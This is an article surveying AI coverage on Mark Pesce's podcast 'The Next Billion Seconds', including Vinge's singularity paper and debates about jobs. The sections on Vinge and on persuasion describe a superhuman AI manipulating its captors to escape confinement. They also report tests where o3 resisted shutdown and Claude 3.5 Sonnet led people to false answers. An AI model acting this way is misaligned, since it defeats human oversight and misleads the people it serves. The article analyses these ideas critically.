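# Artificial intelligence on Mark Pesce's podcast "The Next Billion Seconds"

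## The podcast, its host and its AI episodes

"The Next Billion Seconds" is an Australian podcast about how technology changes the way people live and work. The futurist Mark Pesce has hosted it since 2017. Artificial intelligence came up in the first season, alongside robots, games and digital currencies, and has been the podcast's most common subject since 2025.

Pesce, an American who moved to Australia in 2003, is best known for VRML (Virtual Reality Modeling Language), an early standard for 3D on the web that he developed with the engineer Tony Parisi in the 1990s. He has written a column for The Register, an online IT publication, since 2014, and has another in the Australian science magazine COSMOS. In 2023 BCS (the British Computer Society) published his *Getting Started with ChatGPT and AI Chatbots*, a beginner's book that covers simple prompts, autonomous agents and whether a chatbot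 will take the reader's job. He also co-founded a consultancy, Wisely AI, with Drew Smith, who regularly appears on the podcast's car episodes. According to ADAPT's directory entry *Wisely AI*, the firm helps organisations draw up generative AI strategy and policy, and trains their staff.

The book and the consultancy gave Pesce a commercial interest in the subject of his show. A firm that teaches the safe use of AI needs its clients to think the tools are valuable but too tricky to adopt without help, so that interest does not simply favour enthusiasm. "Always Imperfect", his 2025 series about AI in business, opens with the same two ideas, describing the tools as "amazing (but unreliable)". Pesce disclosed the connection in the episode's notes in The Next Billion Seconds, where he introduces Smith as a co-founder of Wisely AI and adds that he "was the other co-founder". The past tense leaves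 it unclear whether he still had a stake in September 2025. The book was still being promoted then. BCS (2025) scheduled a free webinar with him for 16 December on topics including which tasks "resist" automation, two months after he had given a whole episode to similar advice.

Some of the guests are also close to Pesce. Genevieve Bell and Ken Goldberg both appeared in the first season and later endorsed the book, and Erik Davis and Rob Tercek are old friends. A host who is close to his guests is usually better at getting them to talk than at testing what they say.

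### From PodcastOne to Ampel

A billion seconds is about 31.7 years. Pesce used "The Next Billion Seconds" as a book title in 2012. In the notes to *VALE* (2024), a rerun of a 2019 interview with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the producers credit Vinge with inspiring the podcast's name. Vinge coined the term "technological singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and events become unpredictable to us. The producers write that he conceived of it "over a billion seconds ago". They probably mean his writing of the 1980s, because the 1993 NASA talk they mention was only 26 years old at the time of the interview.

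PodcastOne Australia, a network belonging to the radio company Southern Cross Austereo, produced the early seasons. The show won the Technology and Science category of the Australian Podcast Awards on 5 May 2018 (Radio Today, *PodcastOne’s ‘The Next Billion Seconds’ wins Australian Podcast Award*, 2018). In April 2022 Pesce moved to Ampel, an independent podcast company in Sydney (Mediaweek, *Mark Pesce's The Next Billion Seconds podcast moves to Ampel*, 2022). In its press release, Ampel invited brands to partner with or sponsor the show. The insurer GIO and the carmaker BMW later sponsored the 2023 car season.

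The same press release lists cryptocurrency, NFTs, the metaverse, space, energy and cars as topics for 2022, but not AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Pesce's three-part miniseries on it began on 28 November 2023, two days before the first anniversary of its release. Between the release and the miniseries, the feed of The Next Billion Seconds shows six episodes, all about cars or other transport, with none between 1 March and 8 November 2023. The podcast therefore took up chatbots after they had become a mass phenomenon, and its forecasting record has to be judged on other episodes.

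### Robots, Go and self-driving cars

The podcast first covered AI as news, in a special episode Pesce made in October 2017, the week Google's AI company DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, with no human games to study. The episode's notes list milestones at three, 21 and 40 days, and conclude that machines freed from human knowledge show "just how smart they can become without us". Go is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which let a program score its own practice millions of times, and few human tasks are like that. Pesce was clearly less impressed by games in a 2026 script in the podcast's feed on moon.fm. He argues there that the founders of AI were wrong to treat chess as a mark of intelligence, and that the chess computers on sale by 1977 "weren't intelligent". This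 does not flatly contradict the 2017 episode, because those computers searched through possible moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned.

In 2017 and 2018, the first season covered both a program that no longer needed human teachers at Go and the everyday tasks that robots still struggled to learn. Pesce recorded Ken Goldberg, a professor of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, at his home in San Francisco, explaining why driving a car, folding a towel or clearing a dinner table is so hard to teach to a robot. Goldberg called the future "multiplicity", meaning a growing collaboration between people and robots.

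The second season dealt with truth and fakery. It opened with the web developer John Allsopp discussing doctored images, synthetic voices and how to teach children to inquire. A two-part special, "The Last Days of Reality", examined the Facebook feed, where unseen AI selects what people look at. According to the notes, this AI and the "eternal surveillance" of the smartphone made the network addictive. The podcast thus raised concerns about what software does to its users five years before it covered chatbots.

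"The Next Billion Cars", a ten-part series on self-driving cars co-hosted by the innovator Sally Dominguez, started in February 2019. Its premise, as summarised in The Weekly Driver Podcast's *Futurist Mark Pesce discusses the next billion cars* (2019), was that driving would "transform completely" over the next 15 years. By February 2023 the podcast was more pessimistic. According to the notes to The Next Billion Seconds' *The Next Billion Cars*, every major manufacturer had promised self-driving cars by 2021, and "we aren't even close!" An eight-minute episode in November 2024 traced the trouble to a 2016 Tesla demonstration video. The producers say the video was faked and led to panic and "mostly failed" investment across the industry. The manufacturers' deadline had passed, but the 15 years in the 2019 premise run to about 2034, so the lack of progress by 2023 does not refute it.

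The early seasons' most general discussion of such disappointments was with Erik Davis, a writer on technology and religion. *The Next Billion Seconds* (Davis, 2018), on Davis's own site, reprints Pesce's account of their talk about "faith, reason, utopia" and why people repeat their mistakes. According to the account, each Next Big Thing is welcomed as a cure for every ill and then tarnishes. People keep believing that technology can make a perfect world although they are far from perfect themselves, and the way out is to "wise up" and see the human value of imperfection. The account does not mention AI, and the wording is Pesce's, so it is better evidence of what he took from the conversation than of what Davis argued. It still offers a way to judge the later episodes, by asking whether Pesce treated AI as another Next Big Thing or as the exception. The title of the 2025 series used the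 word "imperfect" again, this time to describe the machines.

### Formats, terms and episodes

The podcast includes solo essays, interviews and live recordings. Pesce gives his own views in the solo essays, such as the AlphaGo Zero special, while the views in the interviews are mostly the guest's. The live recordings come from the SXSW festival in Sydney; one from 2024 features Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, chief executive of MIT Technology Review.

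In rebroadcasts, which first aired elsewhere, Pesce is the guest instead of the interviewer. In some, Kathryn Ryan, host of "Nine to Noon" on Radio New Zealand (RNZ), interviews him about technology news, usually covering several topics in about 15 minutes. Others are episodes of Paddy Dhanda's podcast "Superpowers School" and Rob Tercek's "The Futurists". Rebroadcasts have become a large part of the output, making up six of the eleven items added to the feed between March and mid-November 2026.

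A few technical terms recur throughout. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a product that lets people converse with a language model. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Pesce dislikes the word, and in a 2026 script he prefers to say that the user has "caught the AI out" with a question it could not answer. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. In the same 2026 script, Pesce says an agent adds three parts to the language model: a memory for its instructions and progress, tools such as files and email, and "goal logic" that keeps it on task.

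The table lists the main AI episodes. The last column summarizes each episode's question or subject, based on its notes or title. The questions in that column do not represent anyone's answers.

| Date | Episode | With | Question or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero special | Solo | How smart can machines become without human teachers? |
| 2017–18 | Episode on robots | Ken Goldberg | How much can we expect of robots? |
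| 2018 | The Last Days of Reality (two parts) | None named | Has Facebook divided people more than it united them? |
| 2019; rerun 22 March 2024 | Interview on the singularity | Vernor Vinge | Should we worry about machines that outthink us? |
| 7 September 2022 | "Lisa", an AI voice clone | None named | How will we know if we're being fooled? |
| 1 February 2023 | Learning to Crawl | Sally Dominguez, Drew Smith | What became of self-driving cars? |
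| 28 November 2023 | When It Changed | None named | How did ChatGPT grow so fast? |
| 5 December 2023 | The Gunpowder Plot | None named | Are chatbots small enough for a phone safe? |
| 12 December 2023 | Chasing the Technology | None named | The power and peril of autonomous agents |
| 15 December 2023 | Superpowers School (borrowed) | Paddy Dhanda | How should newcomers use chatbots? |
| 17 October 2024 | AI Unemployed | None named | Has AI made us all obsolete? |
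| 13 February 2025 | AI Wartech | None named | Has technology turned to the dark side? |
| 20 March 2025 | RNZ rebroadcast | Kathryn Ryan | Should we give up copyright to beat China in AI? |
| 2 June 2025 | Can ChatGPT Make You Crazy? (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | Do agreeable chatbots reinforce delusions? |
| 1 July 2025 | Does ChatGPT Make You Stupid? (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | What does ChatGPT do to students' brain activity? |
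| 3 September 2025 | Addiction Is the Business Model (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | AI video; a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
| 10 September 2025 | Two Futurists Go "Vibe Forecasting" (borrowed) | Rob Tercek | What happens when people outsource their thinking? |
| 15 September 2025 | Always Imperfect: No Magic Wands | Drew Smith | Does automation still save money after supervision? |
| 23 September 2025 | Always Imperfect: Vibe Slogging | John Allsopp | Will programmers become obsolete? |
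| 28 September 2025 | Always Imperfect: A Better Way | Dave Howden | Does AI free people for better work in practice? |
| 7 October 2025 | Always Imperfect: Stop the Woke AI! | Kate Carruthers | Could regulators strangle AI? |
| 14 October 2025 | Always Imperfect: Building Resistance | Solo | How can workers make themselves harder to automate? |
| 21 October 2025 | Always Imperfect: Isn't It Ironic? (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | Can "promiscuous" use of AI lower productivity? |
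| 28 October 2025 | Always Imperfect: The Climate Question | Mick Liubinskas | Is the data-centre boom prudent? |
| 4 November 2025 | Always Imperfect: The Big End of AI | Alex Davison | How does a very large company start with AI? |
| 5 March 2026 | Anthropic vs. the Department of War (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | An AI company's limits on military use |
| 9 April 2026 | Does Anthropic's Mythos Threaten Us All? (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | Will other companies be as responsible? |
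| 15 June 2026 | Unsafe AI? (RNZ) | Kathryn Ryan | Why Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 model |
| 16 August – 13 September 2026 | This Billion Seconds: AI@70 (five parts) | Solo | How did AI get from 1956 to useful agents? |

The dates are usually accurate to within a day or so. The first AI@70 episode is time-stamped 6:25 pm on 16 August 2026. If that is universal time, it was already 17 August in Sydney, exactly seventy years after the close of the Dartmouth workshop that the episode commemorates. Larger discrepancies are rarer, but the second part of a 2025 car special is dated 12 November on TuneIn and 18 November on Audible.

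### What survives in writing

For nearly all these episodes, the only public text is the show notes, the written description published with each episode. The first two seasons are the least documented. A feed list of 128 episodes runs only from 23 April 2019 to March 2025, and the notes for 2017 and 2018 are undated. The October 2017 date of the AlphaGo Zero special is therefore inferred from its reference to that week's news.

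Producers write the show notes for *The Next Billion Seconds* to attract listeners, so the notes may leave out an episode's conclusions. Those for *AI UNEMPLOYED* mention the fear that AI has made everyone obsolete, followed by "Or has it?" This shows that Pesce thought the fear worth an episode, but not what he concluded. Some notes are also an unreliable guide to an episode's contents. Most of the text for the July 2025 rebroadcast, on ChatGPT and students' brains, repeats the June text about delusions and therapy bots, apparently because of a copying error, so it is weak evidence that Pesce and Ryan discussed the same topics twice. Flat assertions in the notes, especially those in Pesce's first person, are safer to use. Guests' views are harder to establish, because the notes usually give the topic of a conversation and seldom the guest's conclusions.

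The first three AI@70 episodes are the exception, since Pesce's full scripts are in the feed. Readers can follow his reasoning line by line and catch his mistakes. For example, he lists John Conway among the founders at Dartmouth, but he must mean John McCarthy, who organised the workshop. The scripts contain only a file name for a clip of John Sculley, the former head of Apple. In the second script, Pesce promises a sequel about what agents mean for business, but the next episode was about OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. He also gives his opinions in 2026 on his blog, The Watershed, to which he directs listeners at the end of the third script. The blog's name refers to his claim, summarised in The Futurists' *The Watershed with Mark Pesce*, that AI agents became viable additions to the workforce in November 2025.

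## Superhuman machines and everyday chatbots: where the show saw danger

Vernor Vinge feared machines far more intelligent than people. By late 2023, Pesce was worried about much less capable machines, chatbots that made things up and that billions of people could suddenly use without any training. Assessing Vinge's fear requires evidence about how capable AI can become and whether anyone can contain it, while Pesce's requires evidence about what flawed products do at enormous scale.

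### Vinge's 1993 argument

The short show notes to the 2019 interview direct listeners to the paper Vinge gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

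Vinge thought that linking people to computers would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped it would be safer, but he ended up unsure, because human brains evolved through millions of years of deadly competition and a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder.

Vinge based his case for a runaway on a comparison of speeds. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would gain a similar lead over people, and they could also work on designing better machines. Vinge credited this last step to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was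 docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

He also described how the prediction could fail. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot think. Or single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which would have left the hardware of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

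Vinge was unusually willing to give dates that could prove him wrong. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising a breakthrough "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty years ended in March 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. Even that date was a little optimistic by his own evidence. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or as late as 2032, and Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware.

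The most influential part of the paper is about confinement. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had argued that people could lock up a superhuman machine and safely use its results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner gets a year of thought for every 32 seconds of the captors' time. Sooner or later, Vinge argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He called a human-like mind running fast "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, as a human mind is better than a dog's no matter how long the dog has to think.

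He did not think building rules into the machine would work either. Rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought legal bans would fail too, because someone else would build such a machine first.

Both arguments have gaps. The prisoner wants to get out, but Vinge does not show that a machine would. The escape also depends on the captors acting on advice they cannot check. Some rules hardly make a product less useful to buyers. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb is no worse at spreadsheets. Vinge is more convincing about incentives than about engineering, because a company under pressure from rivals has reason to loosen any rule that gets in customers' way.

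### The goldfish and the hundred hours

According to the notes in The Next Billion Seconds, the 2019 interview "asks what happens when a goldfish tries to talk to a human". The notes do not include the answer, and the 1993 paper does not mention a goldfish. But Vinge had made the comparison in a 2008 interview with the technologist David Orban, published after Vinge's death in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). Vinge remarks there that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. People would be in the goldfish's position, unable to follow a superhuman mind's reasons, so any detailed forecast of its behaviour, including Vinge's, is suspect.

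In 2008 Vinge thought the problem might matter less if the change took years, because people could become more intelligent along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he planned to "ride that curve" and expected to understand what was going on. Vinge was frightened of a "hard take-off", in which everything happens in about a hundred hours. Most of his friends thought this very unlikely, but he found it imaginable, partly because the Slammer computer worm had, as he remembered it, reached nearly every available target in the world within about 20 minutes. The worm is poor evidence, though, because it copied a finished program, whereas a self-improving machine would have to invent something better at each step.

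### Did fear of the singularity get Sam Altman fired?

The 2024 notes also suggest that Vinge's scenario was "possibly an element" in the brief dismissal of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, in November 2023. The public evidence mostly points to other causes. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, after Altman returned, OpenAI launched an internal investigation and three people left the board.

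OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024, two weeks before the rerun. The firm had concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had already reinstated Altman by then, so its summary is not conclusive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in May that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of at least one director's complaint. But a board's distrust of its chief executive is a much more ordinary problem than a machine escaping human control.

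### "Good enough" AI for billions

The miniseries began eleven days after Altman's dismissal. *When It Changed* (Pesce, 2023) told the story of ChatGPT's first year and how it became a weapon in the long feud between Microsoft and Google. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was putting its models into its own products, and Google responded with a chatbot called Bard. According to the notes, billions of people now had access to "good enough" AI, and ChatGPT was the fastest-growing app in history. However, Meta's social network Threads had already broken that record in July 2023, when it signed up 100 million people in five days, compared with about two months for ChatGPT.

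In Pesce's account of the danger, the rivalry explains why chatbots were released so quickly. In an interview with Paddy Dhanda, released in the feed of *The Next Billion Seconds with Mark Pesce* on 15 December 2023, he described reading in bed one morning in May that Microsoft would build a chatbot into Windows. He realised that about a billion people were going to get a powerful tool and that "none of them had been taught how to use it", so he agreed to write his beginner's book.

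In the same interview he said that about two billion people already had what he "laughingly" called "weapons grade AI", though he added that he was only half joking. With Meta's apps included, he put the total at 3 to 3.5 billion. He also called the technology "really buggy". His example of the harm involved an everyday chatbot. A lawyer mistook ChatGPT for a legal database and filed a brief full of fake cases it had generated. Pesce was not gloomy overall, and he expected people to end up checking AI's output rather than losing their jobs.

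In *The Gunpowder Plot*, Pesce moved on to LLaMA, a Meta language model small enough to run on a smartphone. The subtitle attributes the chatbot on the listener's phone to Meta, but outsiders did much of the work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, credits Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp, released in March 2023, with making it possible to run one on consumer hardware. A model on a phone raises a different safety problem from ChatGPT because its maker cannot watch how people use it, filter its answers or withdraw it. The notes include the question of whether such models are safe, but no answer.

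They do forecast that chatbots would be everywhere by the end of 2024, "inside almost everything", though that phrase is too vague to score. In October 2024 Pesce put the number of people with access through Microsoft, Google and Meta at around three billion. This is weaker support for the forecast than it seems, because the figure is no higher than his estimate of ten months earlier, which had counted Meta's users before Meta had finished adding the feature. The chatbots also arrived mostly as services run by very large companies, whereas the episode had been about small models that run on the user's own device. Having access to a chatbot also doesn't mean using it. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, discusses whether having a billion users is a disadvantage for OpenAI, and a billion is well short of three billion.

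The last episode was about agents. According to the notes, these had been an impossible dream for almost forty years but were suddenly easy to create, and people were already using them as weapons of "mass disinformation". This is the miniseries' most alarming claim and its least supported, because Pesce names no campaign in the notes. The agents of 2023 were easy to start but tended to lose track of their task, and Pesce later dated their arrival as useful workers to November 2025. By September 2025 he had also discussed with Rob Tercek why Kremlin propagandists now write for machines instead of people. This method doesn't require agents, because the propagandists publish large amounts of text and wait for chatbots to absorb it.

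### How a language model learns

Pesce's explanation of chatbots to Dhanda is easy to follow but wrong about the main step. In his version, a company feeds the whole internet into a computer and then asks it questions. The trainers ask for the capital of Finland, the computer produces nonsense, and they tell it the answer is Helsinki. After hundreds of attempts it gets this right, and they move on to the next fact, with many millions to cover. He guessed that training ChatGPT took 18 months and around a thousand trillion rounds of question and answer.

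Most of the training consists of predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text, rather than people working through a list of facts. Given "The capital of Finland is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "Helsinki" got 1%, the penalty is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers very slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which Pesce calls the foundation of ChatGPT, on 300 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of his figure. The model learns about Helsinki because many sentences mention it, and it also picks up grammar, style and many common errors from the text.

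A later stage of training is closer to Pesce's quiz. Companies turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This stage uses far less text and mainly shapes how the model responds.

Pesce also got the history wrong when he credited researchers at Google with the "generative pre-trained transformer", or GPT. In 2017 they introduced the transformer, a design in which a model weighs every word in a passage against the others to work out what matters. OpenAI developed GPT in 2018 by training a transformer on large amounts of ordinary text before adapting it to particular tasks. Pesce was right that Google first tested its design on translation.

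Pesce warned Dhanda that hallucination is not a bug but a result of how the systems work. This follows much better from next-word prediction than from his own account of training as a quiz, in which false answers would be gaps that more questions could fill. A model produces false and true citations in the same way, by continuing the text plausibly. Pesce also suggested putting a doubtful answer to Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, because the two companies had trained their models "entirely differently". However, both models had learned from much of the same public text by similar methods, so they can share a mistake. Comparing their answers can still reveal a possible error, but agreement is less reassuring than he implied.

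### Persuasion and resistance to shutdown

Pesce's fear of mass disinformation is justified only if AI can change people's minds. There was good evidence by 2025 that it can. In *Import AI 414*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported on an experiment in which the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at steering people towards both correct and false answers, though researchers from many institutions ran the study. But leading someone to an answer is not the same as changing their politics, and an experiment cannot establish what happens when a chatbot talks to millions of people every day. On this evidence, Pesce was right to take the danger seriously in 2023, but too quick to suggest that AI disinformation had already arrived on a mass scale.

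The experiment also bears on Vinge's prisoner, whose escape depends on persuading the captors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far from the superhuman mind he imagined, but it was already better than people at leading others to a false answer. Whether a model would try to escape is a separate question. The show notes for June and July 2025, in the feed of *The Next Billion Seconds with Mark Pesce*, mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down. They suggest that either the resistance was "real" or the model had absorbed too many mysteries and airport thrillers in training. Even if the model was copying a fictional computer, it still resisted shutdown. But staying switched on during a test is much less than talking captors into a release, as Vinge's prisoner does.

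## Whether AI replaces workers or gives them more to check

Pesce thought hallucination would protect a lot of jobs. When Paddy Dhanda mentioned a niece who was training to be a lawyer and worried about her future, Pesce replied that a year of ChatGPT had already shown that "AI is not about mass unemployment". He expected people to spend much of their time checking AI's output instead.

His main evidence was the lawyer who had filed fake cases in a lawsuit against an airline. Pesce concluded that chatbots were badly suited to legal research. He thought they would be very good at the boilerplate that law firms give to paralegals, but that the firms would still need paralegals to set up the programs and inspect the results. A friend of his at Data61, an Australian research organisation, already divided his work this way. He gave ChatGPT the ISO standard for a long report, had it write the compulsory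 passages, and wrote the parts that needed original thought himself.

Checking is harder than Pesce made it sound. The lawyer in the airline case, *Mata v. Avianca*, had asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and it said they were. Pesce praised Microsoft's Copilot for supplying a page of references, "because then you know it's not making things up", but readers still have to open the references for them to help. In the June 2025 show notes, he mocked Anthropic's lawyers for blaming the company's own chatbot for errors in a court filing, and wrote that they "hadn't bothered to check the work". But their law firm told the court it had checked the citations by hand and missed the mistake.

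In Heavybit's *How We Gather Our Thoughts with Mark Pesce*, a 2024 podcast interview, Pesce describes using GPT-4 to write Python and checking the code himself, hoping to become ten times as productive. He could check it because he had been programming for about 45 years. However, he had to work out exactly what each function should do before asking for it, which made programming less fun. He guessed that GitHub's Copilot might double a programmer's output, "or even 1.2x", and the lower figure would save only a sixth of the time. There was also a legal problem that checking could not fix. His client, an intellectual property lawyer, agreed that nobody could claim copyright in code without a human author, so companies were leaving many parts of their own programs without copyright protection.

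The twelve-minute episode "AI Unemployed" followed in October 2024, but its notes don't include a conclusion, so they don't show whether it supports or contradicts his earlier view.

### The cost of supervision

In *Always Imperfect*, which opened the 2025 series, Pesce asks whether the extra supervision that automation requires cancels out its savings. He and his guest Drew Smith, his partner in the consultancy Wisely AI, drew on their experience with clients, who "only rarely" found the tools fit for purpose. Smith knew these businesses first-hand, but he was hardly independent. Companies that hire consultants to help with AI may also have more trouble with it than most.

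Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes with AI, a saving of 50 minutes. Checking the draft takes 20 minutes, and repairing a bad one takes another 45. The net gain in minutes is then:

50 − 20 − (45 × the share of drafts that are bad)

If one draft in five is bad, repairs average nine minutes a report, and the writer still saves a net 21 minutes. The saving disappears only when two-thirds of the drafts are bad.

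Slower checking quickly reduces the time AI saves. If checking a draft takes 35 minutes, the gain disappears when a third of the drafts are bad. If it takes 50 minutes, because the checker has to redo the research, AI saves no time even when every draft is perfect. A company therefore has to answer Pesce's question separately for each kind of task, rather than once for "AI in business", and the time needed to spot a mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes.

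The writer can also skip the check and send the draft on. If one draft in five is bad and each bad draft takes up five hours of a colleague's time, colleagues lose an average of 60 minutes per report. The writer saves only 50, so the company loses ten minutes overall. This explains well how workers in an office could feel more productive while its total output falls.

Pesce discussed this problem with Kathryn Ryan on 16 October 2025. RNZ's *Tech* (2025) describes it as "workslop", sloppy AI-generated work that colleagues have to clean up. In the notes to the rebroadcast, Pesce asks whether "promiscuous" use of AI can bring a business any advantage. For *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 American employees in September 2025. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each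 instance took up almost two hours of their time. These figures are self-reported, and some of the researchers worked for BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching.

Pesce had already gone further that September. Introducing his conversation with Rob Tercek in *Two Futurists Go 'Vibe Forecasting'*, he states flatly that the surge of slop means AI "is creating more work for humans instead of stealing our jobs". The following day, he and Ryan discussed people finding work cleaning up AI slop, according to RNZ's *Tech* (2025), which gives some support to the claim that AI creates work. But AI can create work and still take jobs, since a company can dismiss an illustrator and pay someone else less to tidy up the pictures.

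### Programmers, consultants and L'Oréal

In the second episode, Pesce's guest was the web developer John Allsopp, and the subject was programming, the field where AI was furthest along. In the notes, Pesce credits AI with a "quantum leap" in programming tools, but calls the tools delicate and says they break when people push them too hard. He adds that even when they work, they can produce large amounts of code that nobody understands. This last complaint matters most for the supervision argument, because such code takes longer to check. Pesce then asks whether programmers will become obsolete or stay on to clean up the mess, but doesn't say which Allsopp expected.

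Dave Howden was more hopeful. His company, SUPAHMAN, helps businesses build AI into their work, and his episode tests the theory that automating routine tasks frees people for the work they want to do. Howden says that for this to succeed he has to be the "dumbest person in the room". He probably means that the staff know better than any consultant where a process goes wrong. If so, the advice is sensible, since staff can choose the tasks in which mistakes are rare or easy to spot. But the employer decides whether to use the hours saved for better work or to cut the payroll.

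Alex Davison, who runs the cosmetics company L'Oréal in Australia and New Zealand, came on the podcast to explain how and why the company had started using AI three years earlier, and what had changed since. The episode's premise is that large businesses had "very few successful examples to follow", which fits Smith's experience with his clients. L'Oréal is an example of a large company that made AI work, but it was invited because of its success, so its case is weak evidence of the usual result. The episode notes give no figures for savings or jobs.

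### The job Pesce lost

In "Building Resistance", broadcast two weeks after Howden's episode, Pesce says that he lost a job to an AI and did not find out for six months. He responded by changing how he worked, and in the episode he teaches ways to concentrate on the most human parts of a job, which he says makes a person harder to automate.

The lost job counts against the reason Pesce had given Dhanda, that people would still be needed to check AI's mistakes, though one case does not refute a claim about mass unemployment. Whoever replaced him did not keep him on to check the AI's work, or he would have known about it.

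The invented example also shows that Pesce treated what people will do at work and how many of them will have jobs as a single question. With one bad draft in five, a report takes 39 minutes instead of 60, so six and a half writers can do the work of ten. Those who remain spend half their time checking, as he predicted, but the others have no work unless customers want about 54% more reports.

Copywriters have reported both outcomes. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) links to twelve accounts collected by the journalist Brian Merchant. One writer had hoped to build a business that employed other people but ended up as "someone who edits AI". This is the job Pesce forecast, and the writer hates it. Merchant collected the accounts for a series called "AI Killed My Job", so they describe what such a loss is like but don't measure how common it is.

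### After November 2025

Within weeks of the L'Oréal episode, Pesce had changed his mind about the tools. In *Foundations of Post-Watershed Economics* (2026), he dates the change to mid-November to early December 2025, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He argues that agents could now do long tasks on their own, and that the cost of each additional piece of cognitive work was approaching zero.

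The best experiment on programmers supports Pesce's earlier caution but also suggests that it was going out of date. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to distrust Pesce's guess about Copilot and most other personal estimates, including favourable ones.

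METR started a larger experiment that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though both results are consistent with no effect. Some programmers would not take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR therefore thought the true gain was probably larger.

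AI has improved much faster at whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance jobs, many of them in design, animation and architecture, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, while "Always Imperfect" was still running, so Smith's clients had good reason to be disappointed. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The writer in the invented example would lose about 14 minutes a report at the first rate and gain nearly four at the second. Real projects are longer and harder to repair, but the comparison shows how a tool can go from wasting time to saving a little while still failing more often than it succeeds. The index also raises a problem for "Building Resistance", because much of the work in it is creative.

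OpenAI's record of its own research looks similar. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks staff gave them, twice the rate in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a company still has to judge each kind of task separately. Pesce's claim of near-zero cost is harder to defend, because the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, roughly half a million dollars over a working year. Each piece of work may be getting cheaper, but researchers are buying much more of it.

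Pesce's claim also leaves out the checker's time. Even if AI drafted the invented report instantly and for nothing, someone would still spend 20 minutes reading it. The cost of finished work approaches zero only if checking becomes almost free too, as it did in several of his own examples. In *A Post-Watershed World*, Pesce describes how Claude helped him move his websites from nine servers to four, which roughly halved his bill, and built and launched an iPhone app in 46 seconds. A person can see at once whether a website loads or an app opens. Allsopp, Pesce's guest on AI-generated messes, had become bolder too, since the app was meant to prove his point that Apple's control of its App Store is no real obstacle.

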